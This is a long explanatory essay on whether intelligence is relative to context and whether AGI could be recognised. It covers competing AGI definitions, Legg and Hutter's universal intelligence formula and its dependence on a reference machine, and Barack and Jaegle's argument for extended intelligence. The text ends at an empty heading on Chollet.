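# Is intelligence relative to context, and could we recognise AGI when it arrives?

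## What it means to say that intelligence depends on context

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Definitions differ on how broad and how good those abilities must be, and on which humans to compare them with. These differences reflect an older disagreement about intelligence itself. Some people think a person, animal or program has intelligence regardless of context, the way a rock has mass. Others think that something can be intelligent only relative to a context, such as a set of tasks, a setting or a standard of comparison. If they are right, the question "has AGI arrived?" may have no answer until someone specifies the context, and people may agree on a date only years afterwards.

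Competent people can look at the same machines and disagree about whether they are AGI. Musser reported several views in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because a program that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it was fashionable, thinks today's models don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first or use so much computing power on a simple query. Agüera y Arcas would hardly deny that the models read a lot, and Bach could accept that people can ask them for almost anything. The two could agree on the result of every test anyone has run and still disagree about whether the models are AGI.

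### Tall, poisonous and fit

Many ordinary words depend on context. A man of 1.75 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player, but nobody concludes that height is a matter of opinion. Whether someone is tall depends on a comparison class, which speakers usually leave implicit in the context. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, calls this sort of variation a commonplace. Once someone names the class, we can settle the question by measuring, and anyone who thinks this man is short for a jockey is wrong.

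"Poisonous" has a different slot, for the eater and the amount. An amount of dark chocolate that an adult can safely eat can kill a small dog. Once we specify who is eating the chocolate and how much, whether it is poisonous depends on its chemistry and the eater's metabolism, not on anyone's opinion. The philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, calls moral properties "objective, though relational". Whatever one thinks of that view of morality, the phrase fits poison well.

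Biological fitness is probably the closest parallel to intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives one standard definition: organism *x* is fitter than organism *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than *y*. The environment is part of the definition, so it makes no sense to ask whether white hares are fitter without specifying one. A white coat hides a hare in snow but makes it easy to see on brown earth. Fitness on this account is also a disposition, like fragility. A fit hare can die in a lightning strike before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break.

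Even when the environment is specified, fitness is hard to define. Suppose one organism leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Their averages are equal, but over any two years the first line multiplies by four and the second by three, so average offspring is the wrong measure. Biologists have found many complications of this kind, enough to make one suspect that "fitness" covers several different measures, though philosophers have since proposed a single long-run formula. Biologists also have to decide where the relevant environment begins and ends. Anyone who wants to measure intelligence faces both problems.

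None of this makes fitness subjective, in the sense of depending on what somebody thinks or feels about the thing. People's interests do affect which comparison class they use. A racing stable and a basketball scout compare a candidate's height with different groups because they want different things, but what they want doesn't change the candidate's height.

### Relative, vague or just unknown

Specifying a comparison class doesn't make a vague word precise. A concept is vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact settles, as "heap" does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, naming a comparison class for "tall" still leaves people who are borderline tall for that class. Åkerman (2012), in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, shows that vagueness and relativity to a comparison class can each occur without the other. "Tall relative to professional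 American basketball players in 2010" has a fixed comparison class but is still vague. Åkerman's invented word "tall*" applies to anyone above the exact average height of whatever class is under discussion, so it is relative but has no borderline cases.

Some philosophers connect vagueness and context more closely, treating vagueness as a special kind of context-relativity. On Shapiro's view, competent speakers can go either way on a borderline case, and what counts as tall shifts as they talk. If someone calls Fred tall and nobody objects, Fred counts as tall for that conversation, and so does anyone close enough to Fred's height. Åkerman objects that a verdict can be acceptable without being true. This matters for AGI because if a company called its model AGI and people stopped arguing, the word might come to cover the model even if nobody had discovered anything about it.

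A question can also seem unsettled only because we don't know the answer. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, a mother can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she works out his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consults a weight-for-height chart. As long as some possible method would settle the question, it has an answer that she doesn't know yet. Much of the argument about AGI is like this. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that the AI researcher Toby Walsh offered to "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can't. That was a bet about facts, which testing can settle.

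Ignorance, missing context and vagueness need different remedies. More tests resolve ignorance and naming a context supplies a missing one, but neither helps with vagueness, where all anyone can do is draw a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes judging such lines by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much existing usage they preserve. People can also call a question vague when it has an answer. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends.

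We can roughly tell a missing context from a vague boundary by how a speaker's confidence should respond to new information. Learning that a word has another sense should not change their confidence in what they said, but learning that their case is borderline should lower it. Agüera y Arcas has no obvious reason to retract anything on hearing Bach's standard, so their dispute looks much more like a case of two contexts than of one vague boundary.

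### What people have meant by intelligence and AGI

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the standard catalogue of meanings, gathers 70-odd definitions: 18 from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, but they find that most share some features. Most treat intelligence as a property of an agent (anything that perceives and acts) as it deals with an environment (whatever it acts on and gets observations and rewards from). They also relate intelligence to success at some goal and to how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combine these features in their own informal definition, which is that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

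The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was worried about arms races between countries with automated factories. Gubrud's AGI would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be able to replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. It need not be conscious or have any abilities the job doesn't require. This definition suits someone worried about armies that run themselves, but it isn't obviously the right one for a psychologist.

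The term appeared again around 2002, apparently independently. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the provisional title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* quotes Goertzel's loose definition, which requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was built. So a machine that ran every mine and battle without any understanding of itself could meet Gubrud's definition of AGI but not Goertzel's.

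In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term AGI spread among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks like chess. She notes that common definitions later left out physical tasks because machines kept struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

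OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The AI evaluation researcher Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that this is a value judgement, since what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. AI could also change which work meets that description. If machines do a job for almost nothing, its price falls, and it makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* drops the economic criterion and describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but Johnson asks which humans, and smarter at what. Bennett (2025) finds comparison with humans anthropocentric and hard to quantify. According to Fortune (2026), some critics suspect that companies like the term because it is easy to claim progress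 towards a poorly defined milestone.

### Four claims that go by one name

"Intelligence depends on context" can mean at least four things:

- Intelligence is relative to tasks and environment.
- It is relative to the way of measuring.
- It is relative to the interests and expectations of those who judge.
- It is relative to the time of judging.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Each has a weak version that is hard to deny and a strong version that would be a major finding if true.

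The claim that intelligence depends on tasks and environment has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that every agent is better at some things than at others. The strong version is that there is no fact about which of two agents is more intelligent until someone specifies the tasks. Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection lean towards the strong version. The psychologist Anne Anastasi ties intelligence to the abilities needed for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", and the AI researcher R. R. Gudwin says we cannot consider how an intelligent system works apart from its environment and goal.

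In a classic 1923 statement, Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." Taken literally, this means that each new test defines a new kind of intelligence. A weaker claim is that scores depend on how one tests. Thermometer readings also depend on how they are taken, but this doesn't make temperature relative to the thermometer. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists two scores for one model on one benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. This difference doesn't by itself establish the stronger claim, because the two setups may have measured different things, or one may have measured the same thing badly.

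Defining intelligence relative to people's interests or expectations risks making it subjective. Interests need not have this effect if they only determine which tasks count, as in OpenAI's charter. Expectations are more troublesome. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what appears to observers, in advance, to be an immense space of possibilities. On that definition, a program could stop being intelligent without any change to its code, because observers had learned how it worked. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Musser describes a field that redrew the boundary between human and machine after each advance, including those in chess and Go. This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. It is an open question whether people who do this are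 changing the standard or correcting a mistake about what the task required.

As for time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year AGI arrived. They could disagree out of ignorance, which later evidence would correct. The strong claim is that the right answer itself changes, so that a system that was not AGI by the standards of its day later becomes the first AGI in retrospect. Standards certainly change. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that high schoolers who pass calculus do what people a few hundred years ago could not, and that this doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. But his point makes sense only if some notion of intelligence stays fixed while the standards change.

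The word "general" seems to remove at least the relativity to tasks. We can often avoid specifying what a claim is relative to if it holds in every case. For example, if a substance poisons every animal, we can call it poisonous without saying which animals it poisons. Defining intelligence over a wide range of environments is meant to do the same, and Legg and Hutter have also written a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate.

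How much the choice of tasks matters depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. In people they are correlated to some degree: those who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, which many psychologists attribute to a common "g factor". To that extent, different sensible sets of tasks will rank people in much the same way. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea of a general ability: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Gopnik argues that being better at one thing can mean being worse at another, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, accepts that no real system will ever be totally general, but holds that some are more general than others. This replaces "every environment" with "a wide range of environments", so somebody has to decide which environments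 to include and how much each of them counts.

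## Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence across all environments

Legg and Hutter tried to measure intelligence without anyone having to choose which environments to include or how to weight them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned their informal definition into a formula that includes every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. It is probably the most serious attempt to define intelligence without mentioning a particular setting. If it works, the strong claim that intelligence is relative to tasks is false.

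### How the formula works

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and a player wins them by guessing how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and guesses differently. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern, because the environment can give rewards for anything.

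An agent's universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
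- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A random-looking string of the same length usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter apply K to environments by numbering them all and taking the complexity of each one's number.

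No program can compute K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition of intelligence does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to turn the definition into a practical test.

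The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit a little structure in almost every environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler ones more probable. It then updates on what it observes and plans for the most reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would rank, but they suspect we might not do so well, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

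Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing power out of their measure. They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. So today's models would not score lower for the amount of computing power they use, which Bach complains about. He also complains that they first had to be trained on text from the internet, but that would not lower their scores either, because the formula covers only what an agent does once it is in the environment. An agent does score higher if it learns quickly from what happens there.

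### Why the environments need weights

Environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, gives a deeper reason not to treat all problems alike. It concerns programs that look for the best value of an unknown function by checking one point after another. If there are finitely many points and possible values, all such programs that never check a point twice do equally well on average over all possible functions, counting each function equally.

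An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or doesn't, which gives eight possible arrangements. If you open the first box and find a coin, four arrangements remain. Two of them have a coin in the second box, and two have a coin in the third. Whatever rule you use to pick the next box, you will find a coin in half the cases, because the contents of the opened boxes give you no information about the rest.

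Despite the theorem, some methods work better than others in practice. If people tend to put coins in neighbouring boxes, a searcher who expects this will do better than one who doesn't. The theorem also doesn't rule out general intelligence, though Legg and Hutter report that Bruce Edmonds used it to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They correctly answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. But any ranking then depends on the decision to count some problems more than others, because an equal average gives good and bad searchers the same score.

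Legg and Hutter base that decision on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for expecting simple patterns. Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same on average, and it will if simple environments count for more.

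The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject this step. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Simple and complex things exist side by side, since particles make up galaxies and people make up nations. They also find the word "simplicity" vague and expect people, and perhaps machines, to interpret it in very different ways.

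Some preference for simplicity is hard to avoid, however. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, so if the weights have a finite sum, the total weight of the environments above the limit must shrink towards zero as we raise it. But this argument doesn't justify halving the weight with each extra bit of complexity, or establish which environments are simple.

### Changing the reference machine

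The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Something that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, a universal computer that is in effect a programming language. Because the value of K depends on this choice, their formula still depends on context.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.9. On one reference machine the maze has a complexity of 1 bit and the card game 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine the complexities are swapped.

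| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score when the maze is simpler | Score when the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2625 | 0.4875 |

A is more intelligent than B on the first machine but less intelligent on the second, even though each agent earns the same rewards on both. A leads by 0.6 in the maze and B leads by 0.7 in the card game, so A scores higher overall only if the maze has more than 7/6 of the card game's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a one-bit change can reverse the order.

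The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can imitate any other if we first give it an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to an object's complexity, however complex the object is. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable machines.

Even a small constant doesn't guarantee that two agents keep the same ranking. If the constant is *c* bits in both directions, each weight can rise or fall by a factor of 2^*c*, so the ratio between two weights can change by a factor of 2^(2*c*). In the example, *c* is 2 and that factor is 16. A is sure to stay ahead on the other machine only if its weighted lead in the environments where it does better is more than 2^(2*c*) times B's weighted lead in the rest. An interpreter of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, raises that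 factor to about 10^60. Legg and Hutter's formula gives by far the most weight to individual environments with very short programs, and 100 bits is large compared with those programs, though it would be negligible if K were billions of bits.

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as we only switch between simple machines. The admission is still awkward, because elsewhere in the paper they work to avoid this kind of choice. They compare an agent that earns 0.9 every turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how long we are prepared to wait. Legg and Hutter didn't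 want to set a level of patience by hand, because they wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions". So they capped the total reward and left its timing to each environment. They found no similar way to avoid choosing a reference machine.

McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same worry about rewards. Someone has to specify from outside the formula what counts as reward, and McCane asks whether any choice is less arbitrary than the others.

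### How badly the ranking can change

Jan Leike and Hutter, who co-developed the measure, proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that even contests that are not close can depend on the machine. They describe their results as "entirely negative".

One of their proofs needs only one trap. AIXI, built for some reference machine, chooses a first action. In the trap environment, that action leads to a reward of zero forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and there is a reference machine that gives it almost all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that chooses a different first action scores close to 1.

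Bad agents can also score highly. Leike and Hutter show that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, such as "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. The proof uses an environment that seems ordinary while the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on such a machine will follow the behaviour too, unless it already expects very little reward from doing so. On an ordinary machine, that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If agents care only about a fixed number of turns, there is a machine on which they all get the same score.

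Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory". "Relative" seems the better word, because once we choose a machine, an agent has a definite score that nobody's opinion can alter.

The machines in these proofs are hard to exclude with a rule, though Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Requiring that a machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short interpreter would not be enough, because for a tolerance of one in a thousand, the machine that favours a chosen behaviour needs only about ten extra bits to do this. Requiring that the ordinary machine can also imitate the unnatural one with a short interpreter may not be enough either. The length of that interpreter depends partly on how long it takes to describe the favoured behaviour, and "do nothing" is quick to describe. Leike and Hutter also point out that a rule of this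 kind needs an ordinary machine to start from, so we would have to choose that one instead.

The proofs show that such machines exist, but not that two languages a programmer might really use would rank any pair of agents we care about differently. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the order of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. If somebody could say what makes a machine natural, and all natural machines gave the same ranking, the measure would still be relative to the choice of machine, but not in a way that matters.

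### The search for a natural machine

Markus Müller made the best-known attempt to find weights for universal machines that don't depend on anyone's choice. In Leike and Hutter's account, he considered a random process that moves from machine to machine, where a move is more probable if one machine can imitate the other using a shorter interpreter. If the share of time spent at each machine settled into a stable pattern, those shares would supply the weights. Müller proved that no stable pattern exists.

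Legg and Hutter's view has shifted a little. They co-wrote a survey with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). *From AGI to ASI* still presents AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. It notes that theorists often consider the choice of reference machine irrelevant in the limit, but grants that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". It also accepts that one can reasonably doubt whether average performance over all computable worlds is what matters for AI in our particular world. As a remedy, it suggests gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it, so that the data replace the arbitrary machine, although someone must then decide which sources are interesting.

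José Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, goes further and uses language models, which are shaped by human culture, as reference machines. A "program" is a description in plain English, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element", and it counts for fewer bits if its words are more predictable to the model. Running time adds a little to the total. Hernández-Orallo used these totals to grade the difficulty of sequence puzzles and gave the puzzles to twelve other models. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, this one has no weighted sum over environments and nothing to interact with. But it lets us see what happens when we switch between two reference machines that someone would actually want to use.

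If we rank models by the difficulty at which their success rate falls to a third, the rankings mostly hold when the reference machine changes. With either Qwen3-14B or Phi-4 as the reference machine, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come first and second, and two small, weak models come last. Some models in between change places. With Qwen3-14B, Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches 105 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reaches 94, but with Phi-4, Haiku reaches 97 and Flash-Lite reaches 125. The two machines certified different sets of puzzles (51 and 38), so the reversal may be due to the puzzles as well as the machine. Even so, the results look consistent with Legg and Hutter's expectation that large differences would survive a sensible change of machine but small ones sometimes wouldn't.

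Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the puzzles are in English and reflect mainly Western culture, and suggests using other models to adapt the test to other cultures. So the measure becomes stable because it has a context, which is human culture as a language model has learned it.

### Weighting the environments that matter

Goertzel proposed to accept this openly. His "pragmatic general intelligence" replaces the weights based on program length with two probability distributions, one over environments and one over goals. An agent's score is its expected performance when an environment and a goal are drawn from those distributions. For a household robot, the distributions would give a lot of weight to kitchens and laundry and very little to abstract number puzzles. Goertzel also has a version that takes computing resources into account, which Bach would approve of.

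Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. You wouldn't want to ride in it, because AIXI starts out with no specific knowledge of roads. Google's driving system starts with a lot of knowledge about them, but would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. An average over all computable environments is therefore the wrong measure for deciding which system to trust with a car.

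With Goertzel's definition, two people who disagree about whether a system is intelligent can compare their distributions and find out where they differ. But Goertzel does not claim that the definition is free of context. It is Legg and Hutter's formula with the reference machine replaced by a distribution that we choose according to what we think matters.

In *P*, David Gamez (2025) bases a measure of intelligence on the hypothesis that prediction is its most important part. The measure adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for the complexity of the predictions and the perceived environment. Gamez tried the measure on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicted series of numbers. He hopes that it will eventually put humans, animals and AIs on a single scale with a true zero.

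This resembles biological fitness, in that a bat isn't judged on whether it can play chess. But someone has to specify a program's normal environment, which is much less clear for a language model than for a bat. The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine again, because that choice affects an environment's Kolmogorov complexity and therefore how much credit an agent gets for living in a complicated world.

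Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a way of judging between rival definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when we replace an everyday concept with an exact one, we should ask whether the replacement is more satisfactory than the alternatives, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is right. His criteria were similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science and simplicity. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish became less similar to the everyday one, but the change was worthwhile because the new concept was more fruitful. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact, but too far from what anyone means by the word.

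Chen applies these criteria to six definitions: IQ scores, solving complex problems, earning rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently (the idea behind François Chollet's definition) and predicting. Chen prefers prediction, but adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, since an agent could predict everything without acting on it.

By Carnap's standards, dependence on a reference machine is a weakness of Legg and Hutter's definition but doesn't refute it. Chen warns that a definition may be imprecise if it relies heavily on words like "broad" and "complex", and the same objection applies to "a wide range of environments". The formula removes this imprecision by specifying exactly which environments count and how much, but only after someone has picked a machine. Carnap also found that people who argued about "probability" were using one word for two concepts, degree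 of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. The same could be true of "intelligence", in which case no choice of machine would satisfy everyone.

### Doing at least as well everywhere

We can rank some agents without choosing weights. Suppose we add an agent C to the earlier example, and it scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.95 in the card game. C does at least as well as A in both environments and better in one, and it beats B in both, so C *dominates* A and B. C will have a higher total score than either of them for any positive weights, because every term in its sum is at least as large as the matching term in theirs, and at least one is larger.

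Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a situation in which they would choose different actions. One environment leads up to that situation and then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for any other. Another environment does the same for the second agent's choice. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, so neither dominates. Hutter had earlier proved that no agent dominates AIXI, but this doesn't set AIXI apart, because no agent dominates one that does nothing either.

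So dominance is useful only if we leave out environments that seem designed to punish one particular agent, which means we have to choose which environments to include. This is still much less demanding than choosing weights, because two people can agree to include driving, cooking and algebra without agreeing on how many points each is worth.

Even on a short list, dominance often can't rank two agents, as with A and B, which are each better at one thing. Dominitz and Manski discuss the same difficulty in choosing between actions. Almost everyone agrees that we should rule out an action if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. But this usually leaves several actions, and there is no single best way to choose among them.

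Walsh's bet about GPT-6 Astra is in effect a bet about whether it dominates an eight-year-old. If the child can do trivial things that Astra can't, Astra doesn't dominate the child on any list that includes them, however much better it is at mathematics. If Astra did at least as well as the child on everything on a list, it wouldn't matter how the items were weighted, though people could still argue about what belongs on the list.

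## The argument that intelligence belongs to an agent in its context

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent and uses environments only to test it. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue instead, in *Extended Intelligence*, that intelligence belongs to a larger system made up of an agent and its context, not to a person or program alone. The context can include tools, language, other people and the physical surroundings.

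### From light bulbs to street grids

Their argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully.
2. An agent's performance generally doesn't hold up when its context changes.
3. If something has a disposition, it will show it in the right circumstances unless something else interferes.
4. So the disposition to perform tasks belongs to the agent together with its context.

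A disposition of this kind, like fragility, can exist without being displayed. For example, a student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen. Having such a disposition also requires meeting a minimum standard, so a rock doesn't count as even a bad tennis player.

To support the second step, Barack and Jaegle adapt a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Three men have Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turns but eventually gets there because the streets form a grid. Notto carries a notebook with directions and arrives more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can't get back to his car.

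The argument depends mostly on its third step. Barack and Jaegle illustrate it with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any bulb you screw in. If you take away any of the three parts, the rest won't light a bulb, so only the whole system has the disposition to do so. They apply the same test to Otto. If Otto alone had the disposition to navigate, he would fail to show it without the street grid, even though nothing was interfering with him. They think this is impossible, so they conclude that the system that can navigate must be Otto-in-Manhattan.

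They infer from this that intelligence is context-bound, task-particular and incommensurable between agents. It is context-bound because an agent may fail at nearly everything outside the context it has adapted to. It is task-particular because changing the context can change the task, as when students are allowed calculators in a maths exam. They call it incommensurable because any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context, so no single scale ranks all agents. On this view, a set of benchmarks, or Legg and Hutter's weighted sum, is one more particular task. They conclude that truly general AI is an incoherent idea "unless the operative notion of generality is somehow qualified".

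### When conditions hide an ability

If you pack a glass in soft material and strike it, it won't break. Philosophers call this masking. Hardly anyone would say that the packed glass has stopped being fragile, or that the fragile thing was the glass together with its lack of packing. Barack and Jaegle describe this example in one footnote and grant in another that masking may still be a problem for their account of dispositions, but they don't analyse it.

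It is a serious problem, because much of what happens when people leave familiar settings looks like masking. A Finn in a village where nobody else speaks Finnish can't hold a conversation, but she hasn't lost her Finnish. We usually deal with such cases by including the conditions in our description of the disposition. Salt dissolves in water, and this is a fact about salt even though the water is not part of it. In the same way, we can say that Otto can find his way in a city with a street grid, and the ability still belongs to Otto.

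Barack and Jaegle raise a version of this objection themselves, and call it "profound". A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They answer by adding a rule that a piece of the context belongs to the intelligent system only if the agent needs it for this type of task and not for tasks in general. The street grid is therefore part of the system when Otto navigates, because he needs it only for that, while oxygen stays outside because he needs it for everything he does.

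Barack and Jaegle's rule seems to give the wrong answer in their own example. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen but not to draw up water, so the rule would count carbon dioxide as part of the system. But it would exclude language, along with oxygen, because language helps people with almost everything they do, although Barack and Jaegle name language as part of the context. They do say that the rule won't settle every case.

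The notebook is their best example. It holds directions that other people keep in their heads, so it makes some sense to say that Notto doesn't know the way without it. But the street grid just makes the task easier for everybody. Barack and Jaegle note that a healthy hiker in Wotto's position could learn to use bent twigs or the angle of the sun. If the healthy hiker gets back to the car and Wotto doesn't, the difference must be in the hikers, because they were in the same woods.

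We can say either that Otto-in-Manhattan has an ability or that Otto has an ability relative to Manhattan. Barack and Jaegle insist on the first description and say that their thesis is about what the intelligent thing is, rather than what a word means. Biologists use the second for fitness. They say that a white hare is fitter in snow, without attributing any of that fitness to the snow. The second description seems better for intelligence too, because it fits everything that happens to the three men and lets us ask how one agent would do in several contexts.

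### Which comparisons have an answer

Things can be relative to a context and still be comparable. We judge jockeys and basketball players tall by different standards, but we can measure both with the same tape. To get from relativity to incommensurability, Barack and Jaegle would need to show that no common scale exists, but they allow quite a few comparisons. For example, they accept that Otto is more intelligent with a notebook than without one, given some measure such as how often he reaches his destination.

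People who make this argument object to ranking all agents in one order. They are right that when each agent is better at a different task, as in the maze and the card game, the agents have no fixed order until somebody chooses how much each task counts. But an agent that dominates another ranks above it however much each task counts, so that comparison holds even if intelligence is relative to context.

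The more often agents swap ranks when the context changes, the fewer comparisons of their intelligence hold across contexts. Barack and Jaegle imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with less effort and would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but he would do poorly on a test of foraging. If both had grown up in George's world, Fred might have done better or worse than George. The patience that got Fred through a long apprenticeship could help, but his readiness to submit to authority might not. The example is plausible but invented, so we can't infer from it how often real people or programs swap ranks.

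We can also reject a single ranking of intelligence without giving up on general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that all intelligent beings fall roughly on one line. It describes an alternative in which a system might have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at something that seems obvious to us.

Barack and Jaegle also have to explain why Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are not two different systems with intelligences that can't be compared. They answer that some features of a context can vary without making it a new context and others can't, but they don't say which. If we define the context broadly, say as "a computer with an internet connection", one system could do thousands of different jobs in a single context. Calling it generally intelligent in that context would meet their demand for a qualification.

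They consider a machine that is better than the smartest human at every task people now do, and argue that comparing it with people from our world would be unfair because people in its world would have the machine as a tool. That may be a good point about fairness, but an employer could still test whether people add anything by giving some jobs to the machine alone and others to people who use it.

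### Chollet on what holds intelligence back

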